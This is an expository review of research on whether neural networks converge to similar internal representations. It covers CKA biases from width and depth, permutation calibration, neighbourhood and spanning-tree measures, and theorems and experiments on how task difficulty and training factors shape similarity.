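Here $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together, $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their overall frequencies, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose thunder makes up 1% of all events but 20% of the events near lightning. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. For two unrelated events, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

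In this world, pictures of lightning and thunder occur together exactly as often as the words "lightning" and "thunder" do. A network trained on pictures would therefore have the same similarity matrix as one trained on words, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA would be 1. The account thus predicts that the similarity of every pair of inputs will match across the two networks, not just that inputs will have the same neighbours.

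Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They built one representation from how often colours appear near each other in photographs, and took others from language models. Both kinds arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them. This is encouraging, but colour is an unusually favourable case, because pictures and words describe the same small set of things.

The assumption that observations match events one to one fails for most real data. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a picture. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which the information two inputs share and the capacity of the models limit how far representations can agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is still no consensus on what object the representations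 are supposed to converge to.

### Why wider and deeper models get higher scores

More capable models usually have more layers and more units per layer. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (ICML 2026) that both can raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common.

Width affects CKA because CKA compares similarity matrices. Each diagonal entry in these matrices is the inner product of an input's activation vector with itself, and every other entry compares two different inputs. Random vectors are almost perpendicular when they have many more dimensions than there are inputs, so the diagonal entries are large and the others are relatively small. Any two matrices with this pattern are similar, so their CKA is high.

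We can calculate the size of this effect for two unrelated representations of $n$ inputs. Suppose that each has $d$ units and that the activations are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. After centring, the expected values of the terms in the CKA formula are

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=(n-1)d^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2=(n-1)d(n+d).$$

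Dividing the first by the second gives a CKA of roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.2 if each had 256 units, about 0.5 with 1,024 units, and about 0.8 with 4,096 units. Units in real networks are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent units and their scores are inflated less. But the problem is relevant to the picture-caption experiment, where the ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8.

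Wider layers also make real similarity look larger than it is. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share part of their signal and have a true CKA of, say, 0.25. If the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1.

Some measures don't have this problem. In their simulations with random data, RSA stayed near zero at every width. The nearest-neighbour score has a small baseline that depends on the number of inputs and neighbours but not on width.

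Depth inflates scores because researchers often report only the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 24-layer models have 576. If the pairs' scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 576 about 3.1. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect with layers of random numbers. The best CKA rose as they added layers, although no layer in one model was related to any layer in the other.

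### Shuffling the captions

To find out how much similarity arises by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one. This changes only the pairing and leaves the activations and the models' width and depth the same. Any similarity that remains on average can't come from a real match between pictures and captions.

Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs in the same way for every layer, compare all the pairs of layers again and keep the best score. They repeat this several hundred times to estimate the best scores that unrelated models of the same width and depth would get. Each repeat has to include choosing the best pair, because deeper models still had an advantage when the researchers corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest score.

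The threshold $\tau$ is the value that about 95% of the shuffled scores don't exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score. A perfect score remains 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. For example, a narrow pair of models might have a CKA of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, while a wide pair has a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.8. Their calibrated scores are 0.2 and 0.25, so most of the apparent difference between the pairs disappears.

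For the nearest-neighbour score, we can work out the average under shuffling exactly. Take one picture and its ten nearest neighbours among the other 1,023 pictures. In an unrelated representation, each of those ten has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being a neighbour as well. The expected number of shared neighbours is $10\times10/1023$, or about 0.098. Dividing by ten gives

$$\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{10}{1023}\approx0.0098.$$

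The highest score in the original experiment, 0.16, is about 16 times this baseline. Choosing the highest-scoring pair of layers raises the baseline only slightly, because each score is an average over 1,024 items and so varies little by chance. If the items were independent, a score's standard deviation would be about 0.001, and the best of 576 unrelated pairs would usually score about 0.013.

### What survives calibration

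Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture-caption experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision model, before and after calibration.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
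| Linear CKA | similarity of all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | the same, with a formula that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | positions of all inputs after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | which inputs are closest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | which inputs are closest, in a wider circle | 0.79 | 0.79 |

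The trend in nearest neighbours hardly changes, but the trends in the global measures become much weaker. The Procrustes figures come from fewer pairs because the calculation is slow. Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise in the calibrated CKA scores as models improve, although a correlation of 0.45 is not zero.

Vision and language models still have some global similarity. All 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled baseline on both CKA and nearest neighbours. But there is little evidence that global similarity grows with capability, though calibration may hide a weak trend. With a threshold of 0.8, a random change of 0.02 in the original score becomes a change of 0.1 in the calibrated one, so the scores of the widest models are the noisiest. Gröger and colleagues claim only a lack of evidence for global convergence.

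They also tested whether models agree on how far apart neighbours are, as well as which inputs are neighbours. They used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two inputs falls off quickly with distance:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity between two activations falls as the distance between them grows. With the smallest bandwidth, the original scores were close to 1, but the calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs of models were no more alike than expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models agree on neighbours but not on local distances.

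However, this test may be too harsh. Two inputs five bandwidths apart get a similarity of only about four millionths. If most neighbours are that far apart, both matrices are close to zero everywhere off the diagonal, leaving almost nothing to compare. The models would then fail the test even if they agreed on the distances.

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which models converge on shared local neighbourhoods as they become more capable. They chose the name because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things. The new hypothesis is weaker because two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbourhoods, but identical neighbourhoods wouldn't guarantee identical geometry. If the Aristotelian hypothesis is right, the mathematical account based on co-occurrence predicts too much convergence, because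 it implies that models should converge on the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not just nearby ones.

### Does the agreement go beyond near neighbours?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You and colleagues later objected to this conclusion because CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole dataset, while the nearest-neighbour score compares only which inputs are in each small neighbourhood. The difference in their results could therefore come from scale, the use of exact numbers, or both.

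To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. To build it, we go through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. With $n$ inputs, the tree always has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of these that two models' trees have in common.

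Six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, show how this differs from nearest neighbours. Each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group of three, so the nearest-neighbour score never involves the gap between 2 and 8. The tree has to connect the two groups, so it includes a link from 2 to 8.

Junwon You and colleagues applied this measure to the same 1,024 pictures and captions, using 204 model pairs and the same calibration. Tree overlap was significantly above chance for every pair and generally increased with model size, as the nearest-neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They conclude that convergence extends to global structure, as long as we compare which inputs are linked and not the distances between them.

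The strong correlation is less surprising than it looks, because most of the tree's links are local. If no distances are tied, the tree links every input to its nearest neighbour. Each link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in each tree join nearest neighbours. Two models could share many of these links and still differ in how the larger groups connect. Junwon You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry. A stronger test of global agreement would count only the links that connect separate groups.

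Their experiments on distance are more informative than the narrow-bandwidth test. They kept the same shared neighbours and shared tree links, but gave each one a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree on its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models, adjusted for overall scale. A smaller $\tau$ makes the comparison stricter. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the calibration threshold.

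| τ | Weight of a link if its two lengths differ by 10% | Share of the nearest-neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores fall at almost the same rate for both measures, which suggests that scale matters less here than requiring equal distances. If every shared link had the same mismatch, that mismatch would have to be about 17% to produce the first row's result for nearest neighbours, and about 10% to produce the second row's. So the models seem to agree roughly on these distances, but this may not mean much, since distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be similar anyway.

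Stricter weights are bound to lower the scores, so it is more useful to ask whether larger models still score higher. Junwon You and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and score within each model family, then averaged the correlations.

| What varies in size | Measure | No distance requirement | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | nearest neighbours | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
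| Language model | tree | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.128 |
| Vision model | nearest neighbours | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.363 |
| Vision model | tree | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | −0.174 |

From τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001, the trend weakens by a statistically significant amount in all four rows. But at τ = 0.1, it is still mostly intact for vision models, while for language models it has fallen by about half or more. The last column deserves less weight because a setting that strict counts almost only links whose lengths happen to match to within a few hundredths of a percent. Each family also has only three to five models.

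The two studies therefore differ more in their interpretations than in their measurements. Both find that better models agree more on which inputs belong together, and that this trend is weaker for exact distances. Neither gives good evidence that the full geometry converges. They differ on whether to call the convergence they do find "local", and the tree measure can't fully settle this because many of its links are themselves local.

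### Videos and other test data

Both groups also compared language models with video models, using 1,024 videos and their descriptions. Gröger and colleagues tested four sizes of VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of videos. After calibration, CKA again showed no trend as the language model's capability increased. Nearest-neighbour agreement rose with capability for the two larger video models but not for the two smaller ones, apparently because they were too weak.

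Junwon You and colleagues compared 11 visual models with 13 language models. All 143 pairs scored significantly above chance on both nearest neighbours and tree overlap. Requiring closer agreement on distances again lowered the scores and flattened the trend. At the strictest setting, 86.0% of the pairs remained significant on nearest neighbours, but only 46.9% did on tree overlap, the global measure.

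Eight of those 11 visual models were given only the middle frame of each video, so the agreement between video and language may depend largely on what a single picture shows, such as objects and setting, rather than on how events unfold.

The video results are a useful extension, but these studies are not fully independent replications. They share a calibration method, and for pictures they use the same 1,024 examples and largely the same language models. Most of those models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in the much more capable models released since.

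The choice of test examples can also affect the scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain agreement fully, because a representation depends on the test data as well as the model. For instance, if a set of pictures includes a few lighthouses, a few beetles and a few cathedrals, two models could find the same neighbours just by recognising these categories. If all 1,024 pictures showed beetles, the models would have to agree on finer details. A rising score on Wikipedia pictures might therefore show that better models share the same broad categories, without showing whether they agree within them.

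### Agreement doesn't show what models represent

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses what philosophers call the disjunction problem to argue that even perfect agreement between models would not show that they represent reality. Suppose something in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. We could say that this brain activity represents horses and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "horse or cow in the dark" and is always right. We can't determine which description is correct just from knowing when the activity occurs.

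Similarity scores have the same limitation, because they depend only on how activations vary across inputs. With the coloured digits, for example, a high score between two networks would not show whether either had detected colour or shape. Nor would it be evidence that they had found the more important feature, since both could rely on the same accidental pattern. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that what the Platonic hypothesis treats as genuine representation may be spurious correlations of this kind, and recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

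The objection applies to the conjecture about reality, not to the measured trend. It is also weaker when the models learn from different kinds of data. A model trained only on captions can't rely on background colour unless the captions mention it, so agreement between vision and language models rules out some accidental explanations, but not all, because people choose which pictures to take and which details to describe. If photographers and caption writers both favour famous buildings over ordinary ones, for example, both kinds of model could learn the same skewed view of the world.

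## Do harder tasks leave fewer possible representations?

Harder tasks rule out representations that lose necessary information, but the remaining representations can still differ greatly in geometry. This matters for the strongest argument that performance itself makes networks alike. According to that argument, each new demand rules out some possible solutions, so networks that meet enough demands should differ little.

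### Two versions of the argument

Huh and colleagues call their version of this idea the multitask scaling hypothesis. Fewer representations work well for twenty tasks than for ten, so fewer are possible for a general-purpose model than for a specialised one. They also count every training example as a constraint, which extends the argument to models that learn a single task from more data.

Adding tasks can't enlarge the set of suitable representations, because a representation that supports all twenty tasks also supports any ten of them. But the conclusion also requires the remaining representations to be more alike, and this doesn't follow. Suppose ten networks solve a task, nine with identical representations and one with a completely different one. Only 9 of the 45 possible pairs differ. If an extra task rules out eight of the nine identical networks, the only remaining pair differs.

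In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which is that, for an architecture of a given size, the solutions to a hard task should be less spread out than those to an easy one. The principle needs different premises from Huh and colleagues' idea, though they treat it as an earlier name for the same idea. Recognising faces is harder than telling day from night, yet a network that recognises faces may be useless for telling day from night. The solutions to the hard task are therefore not a subset of the solutions to the easy one, and we need some other reason to expect them to be closer together. We also need measures of difficulty and spread, both of which Cao and Yamins left informal.

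The fixed size also matters because more capable models are often larger, and a larger network has more possible representations to begin with. A model trained on more tasks may therefore not have fewer possible representations if it is also larger.

### What a classifier has to keep

Information theory gives the elimination argument a precise form. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compare two layers by what each reveals about a task. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the layers' activations and $Y$ is the correct answer, the layers agree on the task when

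$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0.$$

The first term is the information that $Z_2$ adds about the answer once we know $Z_1$, and the second is what $Z_1$ adds once we know $Z_2$. Almudévar and Ortega call this functional similarity, but it concerns what an ideal reader could extract from each layer, not whether the networks' outputs match.

They then treat representational similarity as a special case where the task is to reconstruct the input. Two layers are representationally similar in this sense if they contain exactly the same information about the input.

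For example, suppose a picture shows a circle, an oval, a square or a triangle, in either red or blue, with all eight combinations equally likely. A network that has to name the shape can keep or discard the colour. The table shows how many bits of information three possible layers contain about the answers to four tasks.

| Task | Layer that keeps only whether there are corners | Layer that keeps the shape | Layer that keeps shape and colour |
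|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shape have corners? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which shape is it? | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Which colour is it? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reconstruct the picture | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second and third layers agree on naming the shape, so they must also agree on whether it has corners, because the shape determines that answer. Almudévar and Ortega prove more generally that agreement on one task guarantees agreement on any task whose answers we can work out from the first task's answers. The reverse isn't guaranteed, since the first two layers agree about corners but not about which shape it is. Agreement on reconstruction is the strongest kind, because the input determines the answer to every such task.

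This supports the elimination argument, at least for information. Naming the shape rules out the first layer, and naming the colour as well rules out the second. More generally, if the tasks' answers together determine the whole input, any two networks that solve all of them perfectly must contain the same information. But the answers to ordinary tasks determine much less than the whole input. For example, a network can classify thousands of kinds of object in photographs without keeping the position of every blade of grass.

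### Testing agreement on fine and coarse labels

Almudévar and Ortega tested their account on 58 trained vision models, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they stitched the early part of one network to the late part of the other, in both directions. They divided each hybrid's accuracy by that of the network supplying its late layers, then took the lower of the two ratios. Both directions matter because a layer that encodes shape and colour can supply everything a layer that encodes only shape contains, but not the other way round.

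CIFAR-100 suits the test because its 100 classes form 20 broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on the 100 classes, froze them, and gave each a new final layer for the 20 groups. Almost all pairs of layers agreed at least as well on the groups as on the classes. Some of this advantage is built into the scores, because a hybrid guessing at random is right 5% of the time on the groups and 1% on the classes.

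The experiment confirms that networks that agree on a fine task also agree on a coarser one. It doesn't show that training on a finer task makes networks more alike, because both tests used the same networks. To test that, we would need to train one set of networks on the 100 classes and another on the 20 groups, then compare pairs of networks within each set.

Almudévar and Ortega also checked whether layers that score highly on stitching have similar representations. Nearly all pairs with very high similarity had a stitching ratio above 0.95, but so did many pairs with low similarity. All their models were supervised image classifiers, and they compared convolutional networks only with other convolutional networks, so the results may not apply to language models.

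### The same information in a different geometry

Even complete agreement about the input says little about geometry. If we scramble a layer's activations in any way that we can reverse, no information is lost, although the distances between inputs may change completely. Almudévar and Ortega therefore add a limit on the reader. Their usable information counts only what a predictor from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

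$$\text{usable information}=L_0-L_Z.$$

Here $L_Z$ is the lowest average loss any member of the family can achieve when predicting the answer from the layer's activations, and $L_0$ is the lowest achievable without them. To compare two layers, they predict each from the other using only members of $\mathcal V$ and keep the lower share of variance explained.

The score depends on which maps the family $\mathcal V$ allows. Networks A and B, the two linear networks that copy their inputs, score 1 on the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) if $\mathcal V$ contains every linear map plus a constant. They score about 0.33 if it allows only rotation, overall scaling and a constant. Among the simple fully connected networks in the experiments, CKA and RSA closely tracked the score from this more restricted family, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.91. These measures therefore depend on geometry that may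 not matter when $\mathcal V$ is less restricted.

The copying networks also show how little extra tasks can do. Suppose we give both networks a hundred more tasks, each a different weighted sum of the two inputs. If $T$ holds the weights for these tasks, network B can solve them all perfectly with the readout

$$W_2=T\,W_1^{-1}.$$

The network's hidden layer doesn't need to change, and it still represents (1, 0) and (0, 1) as almost the same. A first task, for example outputting the first input, rules out every hidden layer that loses that input, and a second task of outputting the second input rules out those that lose the second. Every remaining hidden layer has an invertible $W_1$, so no further linear task can rule any out.

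In the experiment with 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues counted the tasks that a linear classifier could solve from each model's representation. An ideal linear classifier can undo any invertible linear map, so stretching a representation wouldn't change how many tasks it could solve. But models that solved more tasks also shared more nearest neighbours, which stretching does affect. Something besides the number of tasks must therefore have kept the geometry similar. The limit of 10,000 training examples may have contributed, because a representation like B's needs large, precise readout weights, which are hard to learn from limited data.

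### A theorem about hard tasks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize the contravariance principle and prove a much stronger claim, that under certain conditions two networks that solve a hard task must match unit by unit.

Their first theorem compares two ReLU networks. If, in each of two consecutive layers, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's weighted sums before the ReLUs into the other's, then the individual units must also match, up to their order and scale.

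This is because a linear map can't create or remove a bend. Suppose one network's units receive $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the other's receive $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. A linear map converts one pair exactly into the other. But after the ReLUs, the first network bends along the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, and the second along the two diagonals. If the next layer uses these units, its values in one network will bend where the other's don't, and no linear map can make them match. So if both layers match, the bends must be in the same places, which means the same units must produce them.

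This applies only to units that the task really uses. For a ReLU unit, the inputs must include some that turn it on and some that turn it off, and the next layer must give it a nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many such units it needs. Let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used units in layer $\ell$ with which a network of the given architecture can bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$. If the first network has $d_\ell$ units in that layer, then

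$$\text{share of units that match}\ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60 of them, at least 60% must have a counterpart in the other network.

The second theorem drops the assumption that both layers match. It assumes a match in one late layer and shows, working backwards, that the units in each earlier layer must also match. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

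### What "minimal" assumes

The zippering theorem applies only to minimal networks, meaning that every unit affects the next layer, no two units in a layer switch at exactly the same inputs, and each unit has some part of its switching boundary that no other unit shares. This excludes the two ReLU networks that compute $f(x)=x$ with different activations, because both units in each network switch at the same point.

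A network can fail to be minimal by this definition even if it has the fewest possible units. The smallest ReLU network for $|x|$ has two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and isn't minimal because both switch at zero. Its hidden units are still fixed up to order and scale, so the theorem's minimality condition is sufficient for a match but not always necessary.

The theorem allows exceptions even for minimal networks. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so weights drawn at random would almost never be exceptional. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends towards the exceptions. They credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with key steps in the zippering proofs and say they verified all the final proofs themselves.

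It's unclear how close real networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that tasks such as predicting text are broad enough to need many of a layer's units, and point out that language models keep improving as they get larger. But Do and colleagues could prune most of the weights from one picture-drawing network, so some trained networks contain much that their task doesn't need. If the task stays the same, the formula gives a weaker guarantee for a wider layer, because $d_\ell$ grows and $m_\ell$ doesn't. Yet in experiments, wider networks are usually more alike. The theorem gives only a minimum similarity, so it's consistent with this effect of width but doesn't explain it.

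The starting point is demanding too. The theorem assumes that the two networks' late layers match up to a linear map, and equal accuracy doesn't ensure this. If the late layers match only approximately, the guarantee can weaken with every step back. In the approximate version of the theorem,

$$\text{share of units that match}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}.$$

Here $e$ is the mismatch in the late layer, $d$ is the number of units in the earlier layer, and $\theta$ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. Each $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these limits for any real network. If every $L_\ell$ is 2, $d$ is 100, $\theta$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.1, the theorem guarantees a match for 96% of units one layer back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back, the formula gives a negative number,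 so the theorem no longer guarantees that any units match.

### How the theorem compares with trained networks

Yamins and Nayebi report no new experiments in *Contravariance Theory*. Their main illustration comes from Thobani and colleagues (2025), who trained networks similar to AlexNet from different random weights. The networks' activations were close to a linear match before each layer's nonlinearity, much further from one after it, and closer again in the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi take this repeating pattern as a sign that the networks put shared information into matching units.

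Other results fit the theory less well. If the theorem's conditions held closely, nearly every used unit would have a counterpart in the other network. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the units in the fourth layer of their classifier had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Kapoor and colleagues' scores for matching units were above chance but ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Some units in trained convolutional networks therefore seem to match, as the theory predicts, but far from all of them do.

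Yamins and Nayebi predict that individual units in two transformers will match inside the blocks, where the nonlinearities act. The residual stream, a running total that each block adds its results to and passes on to the next, should match only up to a linear map. This could explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no special role for individual units in vision transformers. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing units inside the blocks.

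As with the two spam filters, even a perfect match between units doesn't ensure a high CKA. For example, if a layer has 100 uncorrelated ReLU units with equal variance, and we make one unit's activations ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, linear CKA between the old and new layers is only about 0.2. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that CKA and RSA can give very different scores to networks whose units match, and they propose removing such differences before comparing networks.

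The theorem also can't explain why vision models and language models share nearest neighbours, because it applies only to two solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi hope that similar methods could eventually apply to networks trained on different tasks.

### Recurrent networks on harder tasks

Huang, Rajan and colleagues tested the contravariance principle by changing the difficulty of a task and measuring how much the trained networks varied. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 per condition, each starting from different random weights. The main experiments used networks of 128 units and four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing waves of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

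Adding channels made the first three tasks harder, and moving from two dimensions to three made the fourth harder. In the memory task, for example, a network with one channel has to hold one of two possible states, and with three channels it has to hold one of eight. All networks on the same task were trained to the same error threshold, so the comparison was between networks that performed about equally well.

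To compare two networks' dynamics, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. They then measured the distance between the two rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. In all four tasks, the average distance between networks fell as the task became harder. The networks also varied less in how well they performed on trials longer than those they had trained on. Making the pulse task harder in other ways, by lengthening the delay or adding an output, had the same effects.

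As a baseline, they split each network's activity into two halves and measured the distance between the halves. The table gives the 95% intervals for these distances.

| Task | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering signals | 0.011–0.013 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Comparing pulses | 0.039–0.064 | 0.025–0.032 |
| Producing waves | 0.057–0.102 | 0.048–0.073 |
| Tracking position | 0.023–0.037 | 0.010–0.018 |

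Distances between different networks averaged about ten times the baseline, so although harder tasks made the networks more alike, they did not bring them to a single solution. The baseline also tended to be lower in the hardest version of each task. The measure may therefore give smaller values on harder tasks in general, which would explain some of the fall in distance between networks.

Weights, by contrast, were further apart in networks trained on harder tasks, even after Huang and colleagues found the best reordering of the units. If the networks had been moving towards a match between individual units, we would expect their reordered weights to become more alike. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that redundant units allow the same computation to have different weights, which could explain this result. They also suggest reordering and rescaling, but the measure already corrects for reordering,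 and these networks use tanh units, which don't have the rescaling symmetry of ReLUs. Networks trained on harder tasks also moved further from their starting weights, which could increase the distance between networks.

Huang and colleagues compared activations with a version of CCA and found no consistent rise in similarity as tasks became harder. They argue that this measure is poorly suited to recurrent networks because it treats each moment separately and ignores how one state leads to the next. That's a good reason to study dynamics, but their clearest support for contravariance comes from the dynamics, so it doesn't show that activations become more alike.

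Harder tasks might make networks' dynamics more similar partly by changing how the networks learn, and not only by ruling out solutions. Harder tasks made the networks change their initial features more. When Huang and colleagues strengthened this kind of learning directly, without changing the task, the networks' dynamics also became more alike.

We also can't count the possible solutions by training fifty networks, because training tends to find some solutions more than others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* penalized new networks for resembling earlier ones and found solutions that ordinary training had missed. If a harder task makes trained networks more alike, other solutions may still exist but be harder for training to find.

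The solutions that training finds can also fall into separate groups. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a handful of solution types for each task, some of which generalize differently to new inputs. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), networks trained on one simple arithmetic task used several mechanisms. Some settled into fixed states, while others stored information in the timing of their oscillations. A harder version of the task might eliminate all but one of these mechanisms, or leave two that have little in common.

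## What besides performance makes networks alike?

Training data, the training objective, architecture and starting weights can all affect how alike two networks become, sometimes without changing their performance. These causes are hard to separate by comparing ready-made models, because a better model usually also has more units, more training data and a different objective. Experiments designed to isolate one factor are more informative, though few of them change only that factor.

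### Shared images and shared labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples, from none to all. They used small image classifiers, small language models and a model that compresses and reconstructs images. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and the same number of training examples, so the overlap shouldn't have changed how well each one performed.

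CKA rose with the overlap in training examples in nearly all cases, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data. Sharing examples therefore seems to make networks more alike, even when they perform about equally well. Bansal and colleagues found that stitched hybrids worked about as well when the two networks had learned from separate images. Both results can hold because the joining layer can undo differences that CKA detects.

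Li, Vu and colleagues made pictures that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, so that they could change the task without changing the images. They trained both networks in a pair on the same pictures and varied only the labels.

| Attributes in both sets of labels | Example of the two networks' labels | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | shape; digit | 8 and 10 |
| one | shape and digit; shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
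| all three | shape, digit and colour for both | 800 and 800 |

CKA tended to rise with the number of shared attributes, but the number of classes also rose, from about ten to 800. A network that names all three attributes must keep more information about the image, so the more detailed task might explain some of the rise. Comparing two networks that both name only the shape would help separate the effect of task overlap from that of task detail, because their tasks would overlap completely but have only eight classes.

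In another experiment, Li, Vu and colleagues varied how many classes the two training sets shared, which changed the overlap in both images and tasks. CKA usually rose as the overlap grew, but it fell for classifiers tested on images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the collections they were trained on. The researchers attribute the fall to a wider spread of activations. But CKA ignores overall scale, so a uniform increase in spread couldn't have caused it.

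The mutual information between the degree of overlap and the CKA score, which measures how well one predicts the other, was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both varied together. It doesn't measure how much the scores rose, and the figures come from different datasets, so they are weak evidence that the task matters more than the data.

### The training objective

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. The models were classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models such as CLIP. The image-text models were the most alike, whatever their architecture or training data. Grouping the models by architecture or size produced no clear clusters.

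Ciernik and colleagues mainly asked whether similarities measured on one collection of images also hold on another. For each collection, they computed the CKA between every pair of models. They then correlated the scores from one collection with those from another, and they call this correlation consistency. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on everyday photographs and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on flowers. The models in every pair are less alike on flowers, but the correlation is 1 because the differences between pairs stay the same.

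The average correlation over all pairs of collections was 0.756. Similarity was most consistent among self-supervised models, although they were less alike than image-text models on individual collections. It was least consistent between image-text models and classifiers. Architecture made little difference to consistency, and size made a moderate difference.

The effects of the objective and the training data were also hard to separate. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, which makes the title's claim that the objective "drives" consistency stronger than the comparison can support.

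Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between performance and similarity depends on the test images. Many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet, but none did on collections limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers. On those collections, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. They suggest that varied photographs give a model more ways to classify them correctly, because it can use the background as well as the object. Fewer features may be useful for telling similar flowers apart.

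### Size, training and the kind of image

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, controlled the training more tightly. They trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch, varying the model size, training length and type of training image. They then measured how well a linear map could predict human brain activity from each model's activations for the same pictures.

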